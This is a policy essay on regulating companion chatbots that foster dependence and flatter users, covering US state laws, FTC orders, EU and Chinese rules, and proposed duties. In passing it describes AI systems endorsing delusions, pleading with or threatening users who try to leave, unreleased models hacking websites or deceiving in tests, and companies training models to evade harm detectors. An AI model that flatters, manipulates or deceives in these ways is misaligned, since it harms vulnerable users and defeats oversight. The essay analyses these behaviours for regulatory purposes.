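Many dependent users already know that a chatbot is not human, so a reminder tells them nothing new. Some of the teenagers whom Namvarpour and colleagues studied grieved for companions they knew were artificial. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labeling advice as coming from an AI did not weaken the effect of flattery. Neither of the month-long chatbot trials tested reminders, so they cannot show how reminders affect users who are already attached.

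Smoking is the most encouraging precedent. Americans eventually smoked far less after the Surgeon General's first report, but the decline was slow and due partly to a long public health campaign, and many people kept smoking. Warnings about chatbots may likewise do more to prevent dependence than to help people who are already dependent.

### The California and New York laws

New York and California were among the first jurisdictions to require notices from companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, followed in January 2026.

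| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that simulate a human relationship in sustained, personalized conversations |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For known minors, and wherever a reasonable person would be misled | For every user, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours |
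| Reminder to take a break | For known minors, every three hours | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referrals to crisis services | Reasonable efforts to detect the risk, and referrals to crisis services |
| Annual report | From July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

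California's law excludes simple voice assistants, game characters that cannot discuss subjects outside the game, and bots that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service. ChatGPT fits none of these exclusions, so the law probably covers it even though OpenAI does not sell it mainly as a companion. According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, New York's definition depends on whether a system simulates a human relationship, which leaves more room to argue about whether it covers a general assistant.

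The three-hour interval misses a lot of heavy use. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would never see California's reminder to take a break. In New York, she would see a notice at the start of the conversation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) only requires that notice to state that she is not communicating with a human.

Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the state's maximum penalty at about $5.5 million a year, which goes to a suicide prevention fund. The penalty is for missing notices or crisis protocols. A company that provides them owes nothing however much its chatbot flatters people, even though the maximum looks large beside the $8 million threshold for removing flattery. California's right to sue has the same limit, although SB 243 leaves other legal claims intact.

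SB 243 originally went further. A legislative analysis describes a version that would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed that version. A September 2025 analysis does not list the ban among the bill's requirements, but at that point the bill still required regular independent audits. Companies would also have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself.

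The final law dropped the audits and both counts. Companies will report how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols. A company that reports 10,000 referrals might have referred nearly every user in crisis or missed nine out of ten. The report may include "only" the items on the law's list, so it will contain nothing about dependence.

The first reports are not due until July 2027, so it is too early to judge what they change. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under general consumer-protection laws, as Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. By June 2026, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service.

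### The FTC's questions to seven companies

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC (2025) issued the orders under a power that lets it study industries without a specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak cited reports that employees might have warned some companies that they were doing too little to protect young users.

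The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asks for much of what an outsider would need to apply the fix-or-keep model. Each company must report its monthly revenue and profit from each product, and how long users at the median, 75th and 95th percentiles spend on it each day. It must describe features that made people chat more often or for longer, and hand over research, including A/B tests, that links the product to harm or engagement. For each harm it assessed, it must list the fixes it considered or tested and explain why it rejected any. The order counts "extended or excessive use" as a possible harm, so it covers dependence.

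The order also requires companies to report how many people turned on each optional protective setting, which roughly indicates how many want to cut down. But figures for the 95th percentile don't show how much the heaviest 1 percent use a product. Companies must disclose any link they have drawn between revenue and use, yet they don't have to calculate what share of revenue comes from their heaviest users, which in gambling largely determines what a fix costs.

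Responses to the FTC's chatbot survey began to arrive in November 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year", much sooner than the five years such studies usually take. He also wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases. The FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously, so readers may learn that some companies rejected effective fixes, but not which companies did.

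The FTC is separately investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which it confirmed on September 30, 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi reports that these cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. This investigation can lead to lawsuits, unlike the companion study on its own. But the FTC may learn little about dependence from it, because it follows incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

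### A report that shows the tradeoff

Suppose a chatbot company with a million users tests three fixes for flattery. It gives each fix to a random group of 100,000 people for eight weeks and leaves another 100,000 with the current version. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot endorses a delusion or a dangerous plan. The heaviest 1 percent of users in each group are the 1,000 people who used the chatbot most in the month before the test. Choosing them in advance keeps the groups comparable even if a fix changes who uses the chatbot most.

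A useful report would include this table.

| Version | Harmful conversations per 10,000 | Users still active after eight weeks | Daily use by the heaviest 1% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 8.0 | 62% | 290 minutes | Replaced |
| Reminder after three hours | 7.8 | 62% | 284 minutes | Adopted |
| Limit that users set in advance | 6.5 | 61% | 215 minutes | Rejected: people used the chatbot less |
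| Retraining to correct users more often | 3.0 | 60% | 250 minutes | Rejected: retention fell too far |

The company chose the least effective fix. If each user has 30 conversations a month, retraining would have prevented about 15,000 harmful conversations a month compared with the current version. The company would also have lost 20,000 users and, at $60 each, $1.2 million a year in profit. It therefore turned down a fix that would have cost about $7 in lost profit for each harmful conversation prevented.

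That choice might still be defensible. The retrained chatbot may have lectured people so much that they stopped asking for help they needed. If so, the company could add evidence of this to the report, and readers could judge whether it justified the decision.

Suppose the law requires the company only to "describe its efforts to prevent unhealthy reliance". The company could write that it tested three safeguards on 300,000 people and introduced a reminder that reduced harmful conversations. This would be true, but it would omit that another fix would have reduced those conversations by more than 60 percent. Under SB 243, the company could not include the table in its annual report, though it could publish it elsewhere.

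A company can also hide a tradeoff by changing its measurements. In a critique published by Georgetown Law (2025), three former federal consumer-protection officials objected that OpenAI had chosen its own categories for estimating distress and emotional reliance, had not committed to regular updates, and had warned that later figures might not be comparable. A rule could prevent this by fixing the definitions and requiring companies to recalculate old figures whenever their methods change.

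In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), the same former officials suggest asking whether a company has run A/B tests on flattery and what it found about retention and paid subscriptions. That question is harder to evade than a request to describe safety efforts, because its first part has a yes-or-no answer.

### Outside audits and the White House accord

Companies write these reports themselves, so someone has to check them. An auditor with access to the system that assigns users to experiments could pick some experiments at random and check whether the report includes them. The auditor under Meta's settlement with the states can examine internal documents, but the public will see only a summary.

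AI companies have promised a different set of audits. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord calls for internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight of the most advanced AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as letting the companies police themselves.

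Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed to each hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

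None of these commitments mentions dependence. An auditor who checks whether a company's controls work will examine dependence only if the company treats it as a risk to control or the audit contract includes it. The incidents that alarmed the White House involved models breaking into computer systems, so security will probably take priority. Neither Character.AI nor Luka, which makes Replika, has signed the accord, so it does not cover two of the best-known companion apps.

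Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favorable result. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the concern is reasonable. An audit could confirm that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, and customers might conclude from this that it is safe to confide in.

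An audit of dependence would also need different methods, because attachment takes weeks to develop. The auditor would need records of the same users over time, or the authority to make the company run a new experiment. The former officials writing for Georgetown Law propose that government agencies conduct the audits or at least be able to review them. They also want companies to publish research on whether longer sessions and stored memories make flattery worse.

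### Objections to disclosure

A company has to analyze private conversations to count the harmful ones, and some users will object even if only software reads them. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this analysis, so requiring them to publish the resulting rates would intrude little further on users' privacy. The published figures can still expose people when groups are small. In an app with 5,000 people, the heaviest 1 percent of users is 50 people, and a breakdown by age and state might identify one of them. Companies can avoid this by combining small groups.

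Trade secrets are a harder problem. Competitors would learn from the table in the example that uncorrected flattery raises retention by two percentage points, and one might make its own chatbot more flattering as a result. A company could give the full table to a regulator and publish only the harm rates and a list of rejected fixes. The FTC's order offers some protection of this kind, since the agency generally has to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing material marked confidential. But letting a company keep more information confidential reduces the pressure it faces from customers and the press.

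Once a published number affects a company's reputation, the company can improve the number without improving its product. It could train the model to avoid phrases that the harm detector recognizes, or define delusions more narrowly. It could also choose graders whose judgments favor it, since honest graders disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians often did about ChatGPT's answers. Auditors can make cheating harder by writing their own test conversations and keeping them secret.

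Disclosure rules may also discourage research. The FTC's order covers only information that a company already has. A company that never tested whether flattery increases retention can say so, while a more careful competitor must hand over its results, which plaintiffs may later try to obtain. Legislators could reduce the advantage of not testing by requiring every large chatbot company to take the same few measurements. One could be the share of users who accept a usage limit set in advance, which would show how many want to use the chatbot less.

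## Duties on design, model changes and leaving

A company can publish how often its chatbot flatters people without reducing the flattery. Lawmakers who want more than disclosure can ban some designs, set deadlines for fixing harm, or regulate how companies withdraw models and how users leave.

In the fix-or-keep model, a penalty for breaking such a duty adds to P, the expected cost of keeping the behavior. A duty that applies to every company also lowers qF, the share of users who leave after a fix, because fewer rivals still offer the removed behavior.

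The companion chatbot has a million users who come for its flattery and are free to leave. Removing the flattery raises departures from 5 to 15 percent, so P must exceed $8 million a year for the company to remove it. Suppose eight of those ten extra percentage points are people who would move to a rival that still flatters. If a law stops the rivals too, departures rise by only two points, and the threshold falls to $3.2 million. A company with sales of $100 million would then fix the behavior if it saw a better than even chance of a $6 million fine. If the law bound only this company, even a guaranteed fine of that size would not be enough.

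### Bans on manipulative design

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation since February 2025. Beltrán (2026) summarizes the ban as covering AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort behavior and cause significant harm. A companion that threatens suicide when a user tries to leave might fall under the ban. Flattery is harder to fit under it, because flattery can emerge from training on users' approval without anyone intending it. Eom and colleagues argue that the Act's drafters mainly had task-based systems in mind, while the harms of AI relationships build up over weeks and months.

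The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. It would forbid businesses from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). A company could therefore break the proposed law by manipulating someone into staying on a free chatbot, even if that person never buys anything.

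An annex lists ten designs that would always be unlawful, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). A companion that pleads several times after a user says goodbye might break that rule. But the most effective reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments was a single hint that the companion had one more thing to say. Regulators would probably have to challenge that under the general ban, where a violation takes longer to prove.

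The proposal has weaker rules for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions. Companies would mainly have to let users turn them off. They would lose few users by doing so, because people who like a feature could keep it. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, expects the settings to be confusing and people to come to resent them, as with cookie banners. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) asks for features that reward spending time or money to be off by default.

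Experience with gambling suggests that EDRi is right about defaults, since few gamblers use the tools that would restrict them. An off switch would be even less effective against flattery, because people who think a chatbot is being fair won't look for one. The proposal does forbid designs that undermine its requirements, so a company would not be allowed to hide the switch.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test of "excessive" use could also cover books and television. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but a regulator can justify requiring a switch without a diagnosis when people accept limits as readily as they did in "Digital Addiction". No comparable experiment exists for chatbots, so the case for including AI interactions is weaker.

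Before the proposal appeared, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that existing law already covers addictive features and that a general duty of fairness would be vague. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that proving unfairness case by case has not stopped such design from spreading.

*EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the whole package to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 per person in the EU. But the package covers everything from ticket prices to influencers, so the estimate shows little about what the rules on compulsive use would achieve.

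### Rules for companion chatbots

Several governments have gone further and written rules for chatbots that act as companions.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main limit on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Ban on manipulation in force since February 2025 | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | A proposal, before Parliament and the Council | No manipulative interfaces; an off switch for some features |
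| EU KIDS Act | A proposal from September 17, 2026 | No designs likely to make minors emotionally dependent |
| China's interim measures | In force since July 15, 2026 | Safety assessments and limits on content for minors |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Law since May 27, 2026; companion rules start January 1, 2027 | Self-harm protocols; no passing as human |
| US GUARD Act | A bill; Senate committee approval in April 2026 | No AI companions for minors |

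The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* comes closest to regulating dependence directly. The proposal, best known for restricting social media accounts for children under 15, also covers AI systems. AI companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in binding provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

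Roeingh doubts that companies can tell where attachment ends and dependency begins. When a companion remembers a lonely child, says it missed her and invites her back, no single message is plainly wrong. Companies would have to assess such risks before release, when nobody has used the product long enough to become attached. They would also have to keep monitoring after release, but the smallest firms would be exempt from that, even though a company with few employees can run a companion app with many users.

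Under the proposal, chatbots could not by default reuse what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except for safety. The exception is sensible, because a chatbot that cannot use last night's suicidal messages could miss a crisis today. But memory may be the wrong target, since it made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, although the participants were adults and children may respond differently. The proposal does not expressly address model training, the source of much of the chatbots' warmth and flattery.

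China's rules apply to services that offer sustained, human-like emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). For minors, they forbid content that could trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits (Macau Post Daily, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins, a provider must send regulators a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The later assessment is useful because by then the company has real users whose dependence it can measure. The rules also aim to safeguard national security (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026), so officials could use the same powers to control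 what chatbots say about politics.

Connecticut's law is broader than most American ones. It covers almost any model that simulates human conversation, apart from various business uses, according to DLA Piper (2026). New York's and California's laws cover chatbots that simulate or sustain a relationship. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* reports that companies in Connecticut will have to detect and respond to talk of self-harm, prevent answers that encourage it and avoid "anthropomorphic deception". Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* predicts that this will lead to age checks or significant redesigns of general chatbots. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Under California's SB 243, injured users can sue, so a company's expected cost there doesn't depend on how many cases one office has time to bring.

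The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously and reported an amended text to the full Senate on May 11 (US Senate, 2026). *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* (The Record) reports that civil liberties and privacy groups call the bill's language too broad. Such a ban would remove minors from N, the number of users, but it would not change the company's calculation about adult users, whom a companion could go on flattering.

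Other senators prefer conditions to a ban. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June, responds to worries about children's emotional dependence on chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that a July bill would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

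### Acting on known harm by a deadline

A *duty of care* requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives left this duty out of the child safety package it passed in June by 267 votes to 117. In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

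A stricter duty would add a deadline that starts when the company learns of a harm. Under a similar rule, American carmakers must report a safety defect to the regulator within five working days of identifying it, and then repair the cars for free.

A deadline backed by a daily fine makes P grow with delay. Suppose a chatbot company has 90 days to fix a known harm and owes $50,000 for each day after that until it does. Waiting a full year costs it $13.75 million, which is above the $8 million threshold for removing the companion's flattery. If the company thinks it has an even chance of being caught, the expected cost is $6.9 million, so it keeps the flattery.

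The length of the deadline matters too. On April 28, 2025, after Sam Altman had called recent updates sycophantic, OpenAI restored GG, the earlier version of GPT-4o, which was still too flattering. GPT-5 replaced it 101 days later. A 90-day deadline counted from the restoration would have brought that change forward by 11 days, and a 30-day deadline by 71. But a company in a hurry may release a fix it has barely tested, or go back to a version that is worse at other things. A law could require a quick partial measure, such as a changed system prompt or a safer model for sensitive conversations, and allow more time for retraining.

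A deadline that starts when a company learns of a problem also gives companies a reason not to look for problems, so it would work best alongside the standard measurements that disclosure rules could require.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers must not put their own interests above those of the people who rely on them. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold sensitive information about their users. He calls these companies "information fiduciaries". The case for applying the idea to chatbots is easy to see, because people tell them things they might otherwise tell only a doctor or a friend.

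A duty of loyalty would raise P for behavior that is neither deceptive nor clearly defective. A plaintiff could argue that a company kept its AI companion clingy because this raised retention, even though the company knew users would have preferred something else. The company's A/B tests would be the main evidence.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, also law professors, object that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the same engagement that may hurt users. A statute could say which duty comes first. It is harder to say what loyalty requires when a user's own wishes conflict. The man whose chatbot agrees that his sister is plotting against him might see that agreement as loyal and would see a correction as betrayal. One workable answer is to follow the choices people make in advance, as with the limits in "Digital Addiction", but someone with a settled delusion would also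 choose the agreement in advance. A duty owed only to the user also wouldn't protect the sister.

There is no direct evidence yet on how such a duty would change a chatbot. Courts would have to decide case by case what the duty requires, and a cautious company might respond by making its chatbot bland.

### Limits on what companies optimize

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models built on engagement. If they are right, a company banned from using one such feature will look for another. A rule on how companies choose between versions of a product would apply earlier, when the company makes that choice.

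The mildest duty would bar a company from judging a model update by user retention alone. That rule would not have stopped HH, the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, because OpenAI also ran other tests before releasing it.

A second measure also doesn't help much if the company can give it very little weight. In the earlier example of a company testing fixes for flattery, the current chatbot kept 62 percent of users and produced 8 harmful conversations per 10,000, while the retrained one kept 60 percent and produced 3. Suppose the company scores each version as its retention percentage minus w times its harmful conversations per 10,000. The retrained chatbot wins only if 60 − 3w is greater than 62 − 8w, which means w must be above 0.4. If the company sets w at 0.3, it will still choose the flattering version, even though its score includes harm.

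A stronger rule could forbid any update that increases the rate of harmful conversations, however many users it retains. This would ban harmful but profitable updates instead of just making them less profitable. The rule would need more than one metric, since a less flattering model can become too discouraging, as Claude Sonnet 5 slightly did. It would also miss harm that takes longer to develop than the test lasts.

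### Notice and support when a model changes

The duties so far push companies to remove harmful behavior. Removing it can hurt attached users, so some proposals, such as Platformer's notice period, regulate how companies do so.

A transition adds to C, the cost of the fix, and may lower qF. Suppose the companion company keeps its old model running for three months for 100,000 attached users. At $1 per user per month in computing, this costs $300,000. If 20,000 of them stay as a result, the company keeps $1.2 million a year in profit, so no law is needed to make it offer the transition. A law is needed when the attached users pay nothing, because the company then bears the cost and loses little if they leave. Eom and colleagues describe companion apps as selling continuity, with access to the relationship depending on continued payment. A duty limited to subscribers would leave out the users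 the company has least reason to look after.

Companies' own promises have given users little protection. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI would give plenty of notice before retiring GPT-4o, but in January 2026 it gave subscribers two weeks. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a model back, but the promise doesn't give users a right to talk to it.

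A useful duty would require at least three things: a minimum notice period for ordinary retirements, an end to new sign-ups once notice is given, and practical help such as exported chats and a successor with a similar tone. The evidence from Do and colleagues is stronger for practical help than for notice. The duty would also need an exception so that a company can stop dangerous behavior at once.

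Some critics would also bar a company from restoring a harmful behavior merely to win users back. Such a rule would be nearly impossible to enforce, because a regulator would have to show that the company had no other motive. OpenAI had both a compassionate and a financial reason to bring GPT-4o back, and no regulator could have separated the two. A rule could instead require any company that restores such a behavior to publish the model's measured rate of harm, admit no new users and set an end date. Luka met the second condition when it restored the old Replika only to existing users.

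### Portability and cancellation

European law gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a form another company's software can read. Regulators have not interpreted this right to cover what a company infers about them. A user could therefore claim every message they sent to a chatbot, but might not be able to get the profile the chatbot built from those messages.

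Wider portability would raise both qH and qF, as import tools do. If it freed locked-in users completely, the threshold for correcting the writing assistant's errors would fall from $1.4 million to −$4 million, but the threshold for removing the companion's flattery would rise from $3.8 million to $8 million. Portability alone may therefore make the most worrying behavior harder to fix.

Cancellation rules help people who have already decided to leave. The Digital Fairness Act would let customers cancel online in a few clicks, require companies to send reminders before renewals, and prevent free trials from becoming paid plans without the customer's active agreement (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Its ban on manipulative interfaces might also cover messages like Character.AI's warning that users who deleted their accounts would lose "the love that we shared". In the United States,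 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click to cancel" rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, leaving an older and less detailed law in place. Connecticut has required new disclosures for AI subscriptions since October 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, 2026).

None of this does much for attached users, who don't want to leave.

### Binding every company at once

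An industry-wide rule most directly addresses the problem of one company acting alone. Britain's stake limits applied to all licensed operators. Meta's settlement pays states more if rivals join, which is meant to achieve the same result.

Chatbot companies could also agree with one another to stop flattering users, but American antitrust law makes that risky. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defense that competition itself was dangerous. A court would probably be more open to weighing the consumer benefits of an agreement about flattery, because it concerns a feature rather than a price. Regulators would still have reason to suspect a cartel, because in Ichihashi and Kim's model platforms may earn more by agreeing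 to limit addictiveness, although users can benefit too.

Companies can reduce the risk by having an independent body write the standard, with users and smaller firms taking part, and by leaving each company free to set its own prices and exceed the standard. Agreeing on how to measure sycophancy would be safer than agreeing on which features to drop. A law is safer still, because companies are not conspiring when they obey it.

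### What strict rules could take away

A company that faces a large fine for "emotional dependency" may stop offering warmth altogether. Lonely users would lose the most, including the daily relief that *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* measured. It would be better for the company to remove flattery and clinging. Rules against specific behavior, such as pleading when a user says goodbye, leave companies more room to offer warmth than rules against a feeling in the user.

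Adults may also want a companion that flatters them. If they understand the behavior and it harms nobody else, letting them opt in, with a limit set in advance, respects that wish better than a ban.

In the United States, any rule about what a chatbot may tell people faces a free speech challenge, which higher courts have yet to resolve. A law that required a chatbot to contradict its users would be especially vulnerable to that challenge, because it would regulate the opinions in the answers. Rules on cancellation, data transfers and notice before retiring a model would be easier to defend, because they concern how the company does business.

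Some people will use models that the rules don't cover. A few users have already tried to copy GPT-4o, and a skilled hobbyist could probably make an open model warmer, as Kirk and colleagues did. No one would be required to give that hobbyist's friends a crisis protocol or three months' notice. But most people won't run their own model, and a law can cover the apps that run one for them. Britain similarly loses some gamblers to unlicensed sites, but licensed operators still have most of the market.

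Compliance also costs small companies more per user. A $300,000 safety assessment costs 30 cents per user for an app with a million users and $30 per user for one with 10,000. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the KIDS Act partly does, but a small app built entirely around attachment may do more harm per user than a general assistant with a billion users. As a compromise, lawmakers could tie the costlier duties to the number of users, as China does with its second assessment. Companies of any size can cheaply comply with bans on plainly manipulative replies, so there is little reason to exempt any of them.
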